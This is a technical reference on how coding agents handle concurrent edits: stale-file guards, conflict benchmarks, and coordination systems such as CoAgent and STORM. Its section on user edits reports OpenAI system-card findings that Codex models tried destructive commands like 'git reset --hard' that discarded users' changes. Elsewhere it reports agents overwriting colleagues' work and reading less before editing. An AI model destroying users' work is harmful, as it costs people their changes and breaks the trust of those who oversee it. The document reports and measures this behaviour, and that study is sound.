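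Anthropic documents the text condition for a similar editing tool that developers can build into their own agents. Its `str_replace` command takes a file path, the old text and the new text. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and the developer's program should check that it occurs only once. If the program finds no match or several, it returns an error, and the agent has to reread the file or quote a longer passage.

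This is compare-and-swap applied to a passage of text. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, makes the same comparison and explains that agents need the check because users edit files at the same time or switch to another branch. However, the model has to write out the old text word for word, which is slow on a home computer. A checksum, a short code calculated from the text, could replace the old text, and antirez discusses a compromise that uses one.

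Some tools had no such protection at first. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, added it in November 2025. Feldman's *Fix stale edits* describes the change, which makes an edit fail if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Without a working guard, edits can be lost. Unity, a program for making games, has an AI assistant that can make several edits to one file at the same time. According to Unity's bug report *Multiple concurrent CodeEdit operations in AI Assistant can overwrite each other*, in some cases only the later edit survives, and this can happen without an error message. An assistant that works on several edits at once can therefore lose an update even when no other person or agent is involved.

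### What the guard catches and misses

Each condition covers a different kind of mistake:

| Condition | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the file in this session | Edits to a file the agent has never opened | Changes since the read |
| Nobody has modified the file since | Any later save by a person, a program or a shell command | Changes in other files that the edit relies on |
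| The old text appears exactly once | Changes to the passage the agent wants to replace | Changes elsewhere in the file |

In the earlier example of two agents working on `utils.py`, the text condition alone would have saved the bug fix. Agent A would have replaced only the slow function in the current file, instead of overwriting agent B's work with its old copy of the file. That condition would not have been enough if B had changed a time limit at the top of the file from seconds to milliseconds while A was writing a function that used it. The passage A wanted to replace would still have matched, but A's calculation would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand. Checking the modification time would have shown that the file had changed.

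None of the conditions would have prevented the broken import in `main.py`. The guard checks only the file the agent writes to, and Agent A had read `utils.py` but was writing to `main.py`. Checking every file the agent has read would reject too many good edits, so running the program or its tests after the edit is a better way to find this kind of error.

An agent can also meet the requirement to read a file without having all of its text in context. Anthropic's text editor lets an agent view a range of lines, so it may have seen only ten lines of a thousand-line file. It may also have read the whole file two hours ago and since lost the text from its context. The text condition helps in the second case, because a model that no longer has the passage will probably fail to reproduce it exactly.

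The agent loses that help when it doesn't quote any old text. Anthropic's `insert` command adds text after a given line number. If a colleague has added three lines at the top of the file since the agent read it, the new text ends up three lines too early, possibly in the middle of another function. The `create` command writes a whole file, and if the developer's program allows it to write to an existing path, it replaces whatever was there.

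Shell commands bypass the guard because it is part of the editing tool. An agent can change a file with `sed`, a standard program for editing text, or restore an old version with Git without meeting any of the guard's conditions. Git keeps committed versions, but a colleague's unsaved or uncommitted work may have no other copy. But the guard does detect changes that somebody else makes with a shell command, because they alter the file's modification time and the agent's next attempt to use the editing tool on it fails.

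Automatic formatters, which tidy spacing and line breaks whenever somebody saves a file, cause many of the unnecessary rejections. The agent saves an edit, the formatter rewrites the file, and the agent's next edit fails although no one else has worked on it. Some tools also store a hash of the file's content, so they can detect when only the timestamp has changed. This doesn't help if the formatter has moved line breaks, but then rereading the file is worthwhile anyway because the old text may no longer match.

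### When an agent doesn't recover from a rejected edit

After a rejected edit, an agent normally reads the file again, adapts its edit and continues. Altimate-code, an open-source coding agent, sometimes failed to do this. In one week in spring 2026, it recorded 984 rejections because a file had changed since the last read. Nearly all came in 11 bursts averaging about 90 each, and the longest burst had 295 in a row within five minutes. The suspected cause was that the agent kept sending the same edit despite an instruction in the error message to read the file again.

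The longest burst ran at about one attempt per second, which is faster than most models can produce separate steps one after another. Some of the attempts may therefore have come from parallel calls or from software beneath the model.

Some rejections in altimate-code were also false alarms. *fix: eliminate stale file race condition and fix error misclassification* (anandgupta42, 2026) describes the problem and a repair merged on April 1, 2026. When an agent read a file, the tool noted the time on the computer's clock and later compared it with the modification time recorded by the file system. On network drives and on Linux running inside Windows, these clocks can disagree. The median gap was 651 milliseconds, and the tool tolerated only 50. An unchanged file could therefore seem to have been modified after the agent read it. One user's agent made 782 attempts on a single file.

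It is unclear how many of the 984 rejections had this cause. In the one error message quoted in the bug report, the file's modification time is 21 seconds later than the last read, which looks more like a real change than a clock error.

After the repair, the tool records the file's modification time when the agent reads it and ignores differences of up to two seconds. It can therefore miss a change saved soon after the previous one. For example, if somebody saves a file at 10:00:00, the agent reads it half a second later, and a colleague saves another change at 10:00:01, the modification times are only one second apart. The tool treats the file as unchanged and lets the agent overwrite the colleague's work. This is rare when people type, but less so when several programs write to the same file.

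The original bug report also proposed that the agent automatically reread the file after a rejection, stop after about three attempts, and wait briefly so that formatters can finish. A limit on attempts is sensible. An automatic reread helps only if the model then reconsiders its edit. If the harness rereads the file and resubmits the same complete text, the modification time matches and the tool overwrites the colleague's change. Resubmitting a `str_replace` edit is less dangerous because it changes only the quoted passage.

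### How much agents read before they edit

A single read satisfies the guard, so an agent can comply and still know very little about the code it changes. A dispute arose in spring 2026 over whether Claude Code had started to read less. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI, filed a complaint on GitHub on April 2 with an analysis of nearly 7,000 coding sessions. According to *AMD Director Documents Claude Code's Decline*, since early March the tool had read existing code three times less before making edits and had rewritten whole files twice as often. It had also begun to abandon tasks partway through, which it had never done before in these sessions.

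The increase in complete rewrites is probably the more worrying result for anyone who shares files with the agent. Rewriting a whole file doesn't involve quoting old text, so only the other two conditions still protect others' changes.

The number of reads per edit is a rough measure of care. An agent that reads a file once and then makes ten edits to it scores 0.1, even if it understood the file and nobody else was using it. An agent that searches the code with shell commands may appear to have read nothing, depending on how the analyst counts. The ratio can also change with the type of work, since fixing an unfamiliar bug takes more reading than writing a new module. Still, a threefold drop over thousands of sessions is large enough to need an explanation.

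Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on Hacker News, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed one possible explanation. Cherny wrote that a recent change hiding the model's reasoning from users affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. In a later discussion of five transcripts from another user, Cherny conceded that Claude Code let the model decide how much to reason at each turn, and that the turns in which it had invented facts contained no reasoning. The user had set the reasoning effort to high throughout.

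Later in April, Anthropic published an investigation into the wider complaints about quality. According to Willison's summary in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), three separate problems in the harness were at fault, not the models. One began on March 26 with a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic explains that Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions, which made it forgetful and repetitive and led to odd tool choices.

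This bug can't have caused a decline that began in early March, though the other two problems might have contributed. But the bug could well have made an agent less careful with shared files, because an agent that has lost its reasons for leaving a function alone may change it. An update to the surrounding software can therefore make the same model worse at working with others.

### What agents do when they find a user's edit

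An agent that notices a file has changed still has to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while the models were working. The card mentions commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. OpenAI doesn't explain why this happens, but the model may mistake an unfamiliar change for its own error and try to return to a clean state.

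OpenAI responded by changing the model's training. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good behavior, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits. The Codex model received a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI used the same method for the next two Codex models (*Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, 2025; *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). With GPT-5.3-Codex, it also added instructions to Codex CLI for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

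OpenAI also trained the models that followed on a harder task, introduced in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). After a long run in which the agent and a simulated user have both made changes, the agent has to undo its own changes and leave the user's alone. The table combines results from both that system card and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

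| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Results on the general test were a poor predictor of results on the harder one. GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions much more often than its predecessor but did even worse at separating its own work from the user's. GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in over 40% of cases. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often users lose work in practice.

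Part of the improvement also came from prompts. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 0.83 for not overwriting the user's changes, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same table. When the models also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44, so GPT-5.5 failed the task in about half of the cases where it left the user's changes intact.

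OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a different kind of test, which used simulated email, project management and sales software. The rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.0% for Astra. When the models were given the default instructions about asking for confirmation, both rates were 0.0%. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well Astra handles a colleague's half-finished code.

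Leaving a user's edit alone isn't always right, because the edit may be wrong. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, tested this with nine models and 200 software repair tasks. Up to three times per task, when an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user inserted a small, plausible edit that prevented a correct repair and sent a message, such as a request to keep the change as written. They checked beforehand that a known correct repair passed the tests alone but failed when combined with the edit, so an agent couldn't succeed by working around it.

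The edits lowered the share of solved tasks by 7.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. The drop came from the conflict with the task rather than the interruption. When Tan and colleagues also tested seven of the models with small edits that were compatible with the task, the average changed by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the conflicting edits. Announcing the edit didn't reliably help. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points without a message and 12 with one, whereas GLM 5.1 lost 4 points without a message and 1.5 with one.

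Tan and colleagues then examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Other agents removed it but replaced it incorrectly or repaired only part of the damage. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflict in 17.2% of its failures and wrote a faulty replacement in 37.9%. Models that challenged the edits more often generally lost less, but among selected runs examined more closely, 28% of those where the agent acted against the final edit still failed. More testing didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, presumably because many of the tests didn't exercise the affected code.

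The agents in this experiment worked only through a shell, so they had no editing guard to warn them. They might do better in a harness that reports changes. The edits were also deliberately wrong, which favors agents that distrust the user. In real sessions, many users change code because they know something that the agent doesn't. Tan and colleagues found such changes in 59% of the sessions in a collection of real conversations with coding agents.

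GPT-5.5 did well by both standards. It scored highest for avoiding destructive actions in OpenAI's general test, and it acted against the final conflicting edit in 90% of the runs that Tan and colleagues examined closely. The model may be able to distinguish an edit that breaks the task from one that merely differs from its plan, although the tests used different harnesses and instructions. Neither test gives much credit for pointing out the conflict and asking which version to keep, as a considerate colleague would. OpenAI's training rewarded the model for not reverting the edit, and Tan and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the final code passed its tests.

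## What happens when several agents change the same workspace at once?

A version check protects one file or record at the moment of one write. Agents working side by side make many reads and writes, and the combined result can be wrong even if every write passes its check. In the canary case from the beginning of this reference, for example, one agent repaired faulty services while another built a canary of one of them. Lyu and colleagues timed the steps on a live Kubernetes cluster. The copied service is called `geo`, and its image is the packaged software it runs.

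| Time | Repair agent | Canary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lists all services and finds three with the bad image | |
| 4.5 s | | Reads the image of `geo`, which is still bad |
| 6.1 s | | Creates `geo-canary` with the same image |
| 8.2 s | Repairs `geo` and the other two | |

At the end, `geo` has the good image and its canary has the bad one.

### What counts as a correct result

Database researchers call a run serializable if it has the same result as a run in which the participants worked one after another, in any order. Lyu and colleagues apply this to agents by requiring that there be an order in which the agents, working one at a time, would each have read the same things and would have left everything in the workspace in the same state.

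If the repair agent goes first, the canary agent copies the repaired image. If the canary agent goes first, the repair agent finds four services with the bad image and repairs all of them. The canary ends up with a good image in either order, so the recorded run matches neither. The canary agent would have to go first because it read the image of `geo` before the repair, but the repair agent would also have to go first because it listed the services before the canary existed.

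A common precaution is to have each agent write to separate resources. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, are told to work on separate sets of files. This prevents lost updates, but it would not have helped here, because the repair agent already changed only existing services and the canary agent only created a new one. The fault came from what they read, and their reads could not be kept separate because the canary agent had to read the image of `geo` to do its job.

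Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted no differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. This is a little overstated, because the repair agent saw the canary in its closing check and ignored it, and a more careful agent might have told somebody. But such a check helps only if it happens late enough, which is a matter of luck.

### Why locks and restarts are expensive for agents

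Two-phase locking is one of two classic ways to guarantee serializability. A participant takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and keeps them until it has finished. Many participants can hold a shared lock at once, but an exclusive lock keeps everyone else out. The two phases are collecting locks and releasing them.

In optimistic concurrency control, each participant works without waiting for the others and keeps its writes in a private buffer. At the end, the system checks whether anybody else has changed something the participant read. If nobody has, all the writes take effect together. Otherwise, the system discards them and the participant starts again.

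Both methods were designed for jobs that take milliseconds. If each job holds a lock for five milliseconds, the last of ten waiting jobs is delayed by 50 milliseconds. If agents each hold it for five minutes, the delay is 50 minutes. Agents also read so broadly that they soon hold shared locks on much of the workspace. When two agents each want to change something the other has read, each waits for the other to release its lock. To end this deadlock, the system has to stop one of them and discard its work.

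With optimistic control, the expected time to finish a task rises steeply with the task's length. Suppose an agent reads n files at the start, each file changes at random an average of λ times a minute, and one attempt takes t minutes. The chance that no file changes during an attempt is e^(−nλt), so the agent needs e^(nλt) attempts on average, which take t × e^(nλt) minutes in total. With the earlier invented figures of twenty files that each change once an hour, a five-minute task takes about 26 minutes on average, and a ten-minute task takes almost five hours.

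An agent debugging a live cluster also can't keep its changes in a private buffer until the end, because it has to see the effect of one change before it can decide on the next.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defends locks for some uses. In its method, an agent has to get the lock before it reads, and if it can't, the system drops the operation instead of making the agent wait. This removed every stale read in the tests. It also saves money, because the model doesn't run for dropped operations. But the dropped work doesn't get done, so the method suits cases where wasting a model run is worse than missing a contribution.

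The same experiments exposed a gap in snapshot isolation, a weaker form of optimistic control that checks only participants that write something. One agent wrote a ticket and then revised it. Between the two writes, a second agent read the ticket and handed the case on. The system never checked whether the second agent's information was still current, because that agent had written nothing.

### CoAgent: tell the agent what changed

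A database transaction can't judge whether a change matters to it, so the database has to block it or restart it. A language model often can judge this. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a layer of software between agents and their tools, around that ability. It works as follows:

1. CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at launch. Suppose the repair agent is first and the canary agent second.
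2. Each read returns the value that fits the agent's place in the order. It includes changes by earlier agents and leaves out changes by later ones.
3. Writes take effect immediately.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notification to the later agent's context. The later agent decides whether the change affects its work and corrects only the affected part.
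5. If two writes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent reverses them and applies them again in the right order, using undo steps that each tool supplies in advance.

In the canary case, repairing `geo` triggered a notification. The canary agent read the image again and corrected its canary with a single command, 6.4 seconds after the repair. Under optimistic control, the same agent had to discard and redo everything, which took about 29 seconds.

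Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two-way notifications could continue forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If each is notified of the other's changes, x becomes 4, y becomes 2, x becomes 1, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and is done. The second then sets y to 2, and the result is the same as if they had taken turns.

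Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times with each method. The table shows the results for one pair, the canary case, and the averages. Speed and token use (the amount of text the model processes) are relative to running one agent after the other.

| Method | Canary case | Canary's final image | Average speed | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
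| One after the other | 50.2 s | Good | 1 | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad | about 1.5 | about 1 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good | 1.04 | – |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Good | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Without coordination, 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent's share of correct runs was within 5 percentage points of the share when agents took turns. The shortfall came from five runs in which an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, and optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per run. These deadlocks and restarts used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel.

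These figures don't describe ordinary work, because Lyu and colleagues tested only tasks that were sure to conflict. They took five office tasks and five cluster tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a conflicting partner task for each. If two agents rarely touch the same things, optimistic control rarely has to restart either one, and its results would look much better. All ten pairs used the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A stronger model would probably misjudge fewer notifications.

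CoAgent also requires every tool call to declare what it reads and writes, which shell commands don't do. A second kind of agent therefore builds suitable tools on request. On 71 cluster tasks, agents with these tools solved 63, compared with 45 for agents with only a shell. The tasks didn't compete with each other, so this result shows the benefit of good tools rather than of coordination.

### Separate copies or one shared copy

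Unlike agents sharing a live cluster, coding agents can each work on their own copy. Git supports this with worktrees, which are additional working directories of the same repository, each usually on its own branch. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a typical arrangement called CAID. A manager agent prepares the project and assigns tasks, and each "engineer" agent works in its own worktree. The manager then merges the branches one by one. If a merge fails, the engineer whose commit caused the conflict fetches the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits the work again.

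According to Yang and colleagues, CAID scored 63.3% when its agents had separate worktrees and 55.5% when they shared one directory without protection. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than the unprotected team.

But with worktrees, each agent works from an increasingly outdated copy, and nobody notices incompatible decisions until the merge. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with STORM, a system that puts all the agents back into one directory and checks their writes. STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. It accepts an agent's write only if none of the files the agent has read has changed since. This check would have caught the broken import in the earlier `utils.py` example if agent B had renamed the function before agent A saved `main.py`, because A had read `utils.py`.

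When STORM rejects a write, it sends the agent the current content of the target file, the changes to that file since the agent last read it, and a list of any other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the target file for that agent to keep two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's attempts.

The main benchmark was Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries whose function bodies have been removed and must be rewritten to pass the libraries' tests. STORM and the worktree system each had a manager and up to four engineers. The table shows the share of all tests passed and, in brackets, the average pass rate per library.

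| Model | Single agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% (66.4%) | 24.6% (63.8%) | 46.2% (82.5%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34.0% (75.3%) | 16.7% (57.4%) | 61.4% (70.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.8% (65.2%) | 18.5% (44.0%) | 32.3% (63.2%) |

STORM beat worktrees on both measures with every model. It also passed more tests in total than a single agent, largely because of a few big libraries with thousands of tests, but the single agent had a better average per library with two of the three models. With Sonnet, the single agent passed 99.7% of the tests for chardet, a text-encoding detector, while STORM passed 22.1%. The single agent was limited to 100 steps, while each STORM engineer had 80 for each task and the manager had another 50, so some of STORM's lead on large libraries may come from doing more work.

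When Liu and colleagues raised the maximum number of engineers from two to eight with Sonnet, the share of tests passed rose from 38.2% to 69.7%. The total cost rose from $199 to $429, while the total time stayed at about 13 hours.

Much of STORM's gain seems to come from agents knowing what the others were trying to do, so the version check may not be the main reason for its success. Engineer agents also had to write a short comment above each block of code they changed, giving their name and the purpose of the change. Without these comments, the share of tests that Sonnet passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, only two points above worktrees. The average per library fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, still seven points above worktrees. A team could adopt this commenting habit without installing new software.

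### Why optimistic control failed in one system and worked in the other

STORM uses a form of optimistic control, the method that was slower than taking turns in the CoAgent tests. The main difference is that a conflict in the CoAgent tests made an agent restart its whole task, while STORM rejects a single write and the agent keeps everything else it has done and learned.

If an agent divides its task into k equal edits and brings itself up to date after every rejection, each edit is exposed to other agents' changes for only t/k minutes. The expected total time in the earlier formula then falls from t × e^(nλt) to t × e^(nλt/k). With the same invented figures, a ten-minute task split into ten edits takes 14 minutes instead of almost five hours.

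The tests also differed. STORM's manager gave the engineers separate files wherever it could, while Lyu and colleagues built their tasks to collide.

STORM's rejections are less wasteful, but its guarantee is weaker. It checks each write as it happens and never rechecks the ones it has accepted. If agent A saves `main.py` with a call to `f_A` and finishes, and agent B then renames the function, B's write passes unless B has read `main.py`, and nothing notifies A. The canary agent's write would also have passed, since nothing it had read had changed yet. A rule like STORM's would have stopped the repair agent's write, but only if the system gave the list of services its own version number, because adding a service doesn't change the version of any existing one.

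STORM also can't block changes that agents make through the shell, although it detects them afterwards. It rejects many harmless writes, because two agents' edits conflict even when they change different functions in the same file. A file that every agent uses becomes a bottleneck.

A more precise check would test whether the action is still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to publish a validated data snapshot. The record's version changes both when somebody adds an audit note and when somebody revokes the validation, but only the revocation makes publishing a mistake. In the paper's tests on a PostgreSQL database, a version check blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes, while a check of the action's conditions blocked none. The 80% depends on the chosen mix of cases, since a version check blocks every action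 whose target record has changed. Neither check let through an unsafe action among the planned cases, but the condition check missed all five additional hazards that its list of conditions didn't cover. Somebody can write such a list for a permission or a deployment, but it would be very hard to write one for a function in a large program.

The experiment also shows that the surrounding software should keep track of the version number, rather than the model. When the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models supplied a number other than the one they had seen and it happened to match the new version. When the software supplied it, no decisions led to an unsafe write.

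### How often do agents' changes conflict?

On GitHub, agents usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline. A textual conflict occurs when Git can't combine two sets of changes, for example because both alter the same lines. Git reports the conflict, and somebody has to resolve it.

*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) is the largest study of such conflicts. It collected 142,652 pull requests by five coding agents and successfully simulated merging 107,026 of them into their projects' main code. Of these, 27.67% conflicted. The rate ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to about 32% for OpenAI Codex. It also rose with size, from 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25, then levelled off at about a third for larger ones. A typical conflict affected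 two files.

The sample contains only unmerged pull requests, about 15% of the collection it came from. Git doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolve before a merge, so the rest couldn't be included reliably. Unmerged pull requests have often waited a long time or been abandoned, sometimes because of a conflict, so the conflict rate across all pull requests is probably lower. There is also no comparable figure for human developers. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study in which almost 20% of merges in Java projects needed manual work, but that study counted different things.

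A conflict with the main code may have nothing to do with other agents. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked at pairs of agent pull requests that were open in the same project at the same time. Of the 33,596 pull requests in their data, 79.4% overlapped in time with another. They chose one pair from each of 747 projects and were able to test 716 of the pairs. The pull requests conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as Codex, and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

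This is weak evidence that different products work badly together, because the mixed pairs came from only 115 projects, which may differ from the others in many ways. Some pairs may also be two attempts at the same task that nobody meant to merge together, such as when a developer gives one bug to two products and keeps the better answer. That would fit the finding that in 15% of the conflicting files, both agents had created a file with the same name but different content. In a further 27%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. The data end in July 2025, so they describe agents that are now well over a year old.

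### Conflicts that Git doesn't report

Xu and colleagues distinguish textual conflicts from two kinds that Git can't detect. In a build conflict, the changes merge cleanly but the program no longer compiles. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but behaves incorrectly.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. A shop's software reads prices from a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and makes the existing update function delete the copy whenever a price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works by itself, and Git merges them cleanly. But if somebody looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the shop still shows 100.

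To find out how common this is, Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes to Django, a web framework. Only one of the 834 runs had a failure that neither change caused alone. They then built tasks in which one change altered a real Django function while an agent wrote code that used it. On these tasks, 97% of runs failed, although nearly all the code merged cleanly.

Neither figure measures how often semantic conflicts happen in practice. The 417 pairs came from changes that people had already reviewed and merged, so contributors had probably made them compatible, and the other tasks were designed to fail. An early version of the experiment found far more conflicts among the real pairs, but most were grading errors. The grading ran some tests only on the combined code, so it counted a failure as a conflict even when one change alone had caused it. Estimating how often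 semantic conflicts happen therefore requires running the same tests on each change alone and on both together.

The remedy was a short message telling the agent about the other change. With it, 82% of runs on the constructed tasks succeeded. These messages were complete and accurate because the other change was already finished. An agent that is still working can only describe its plans, and it may revise them.

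### What developers learned from large parallel runs

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, ran hundreds of agents on one project for weeks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents began as equals. They used a shared file to see what others were doing and to claim tasks, and had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have, because most of them were waiting for it.

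Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, so a write to the file failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

Dividing roles among the agents worked. Planner agents create tasks, and worker agents each carry one out in their own copy of the code without talking to other workers. Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) reports that the system reaches about 1,000 commits an hour, though this figure doesn't measure their quality. The system reached that rate partly by tolerating mistakes. When every commit had to be free of errors, one small mistake stopped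 everyone, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final cleanup before release. That is reasonable for an experimental web browser that nobody depends on, but it would be a poor rule for a payment system.

Claiming tasks worked better in an experiment at Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to the shared repository. If two agents claim the same task, Git rejects the second agent's upload until that agent has fetched the first agent's file. The second agent then picks another task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them.

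Each of these claims covers a single task, so an agent that finds a task taken moves on to another. This avoids the delay that Cursor ran into, where the agents all needed the same file and had to wait for it. But claims only help if there are enough separate tasks. When Carlini's agents began to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with the established compiler GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. Each agent then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

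### Are most multi-agent failures concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that look like poor communication are problems of simultaneous access. In the Silo-Bench benchmark, 37.2% of failures were answers submitted too early, which they attribute to missing synchronization, and 29.9% were failures to agree, which they attribute to conflicting simultaneous states. They also cite an analysis that attributes 36.9% of failures to misalignment between agents, which they trace to stale reads and inconsistent information.

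This shows that database terms can describe these failures, but not that database methods would prevent them. An agent may submit too early because nothing made it wait for the others, or because it wrongly thinks it has finished, a mistake that agents working alone also make. A better test is to run the agents one at a time and see how many failures disappear.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using 155 pairs of programming requests that could have come from two developers who don't know about each other. One request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of the matching requests, and the researchers wrote the rest. In the contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions clash, but a solution that satisfies both requests always exists. For example,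 one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, the other wants an option to sort it in descending order, and both agents replace the same line. In the complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together.

When one Claude Opus 4.8 agent received both requests in a pair, it satisfied both in 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones. Two agents working in parallel, each with one request, satisfied both in 16% and 57%, respectively. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, they succeeded in around half of the cases.

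Simultaneous work therefore explains a good part of the failures on contradictory tasks, but far from all. The results for taking turns also show a limit of concurrency control. Serializability guarantees a result that agents could have reached by working one after another, and here that result was often wrong. The second agent can see the first one's code but not the request behind it, so it may remove something that another developer needs. Lyu and colleagues exclude such cases from CoAgent's guarantee by assuming that the tasks work in any order.

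Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changeable data, and it holds up well for stale reads and lost updates. Extending it to most failures would be too strong. Cursor's agents still avoided hard tasks after the locks were removed, and STORM lost much of its advantage without the comments about intent. More information about the other agent's goals should help with the remaining failures, but in tests by Mediratta and colleagues, only telling agents that another agent existed made no significant difference. Letting agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right subject, but some read their messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then built something else.

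## Do agents check whether the work already exists?

The conflicts so far arose because agents worked at the same time, but an agent can also repeat work that somebody finished long ago. Suppose a shop's repository already has a function that rounds prices, and an agent writes another. The agent changes no existing line, so every version check passes and Git merges the new code cleanly. But if the rounding rules change, a developer may update one function and miss the other.

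The duplicates in this section occur because an agent never looked for existing work, or found it and didn't use it. This also happens between contributors, when two people's agents report or fix the same bug. After a lost reply, by contrast, an agent creates duplicates because it can't tell whether its own request succeeded.

### How often agents reuse code

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured this with a benchmark called RepoReuse. It has 75 tasks based on five widely used Python libraries. Each task has five turns, and in each turn the agent has to add a new module with about three functions. Every turn starts in a fresh session, so the agent doesn't remember the earlier turns, but the modules it wrote in them are still in the repository.

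The instructions describe what the new functions should do without naming any library function that would help. From the second turn on, however, they list and describe the functions the agent wrote earlier and encourage the agent to reuse them.

For every turn, a model wrote a reference solution that calls existing functions. These are the turn's targets. From the second turn on, there are on average 1.9 from the library and 2.4 from the agent's own earlier modules. Ma and colleagues then measured three things:

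- Reading: the share of targets of which the agent opened at least one line during the turn.
- Reuse: the share of targets that the agent's code calls.
- Reimplementation: the agent's code skips a target but calls at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. If a target calls five functions, for example, new code that calls four of them directly counts as a reimplementation. Targets that call fewer than three functions don't count.

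The table shows averages over eight combinations of four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) and two harnesses, with 3,000 turns in total. The mini-SWE-agent harness offers only a shell, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing.

| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
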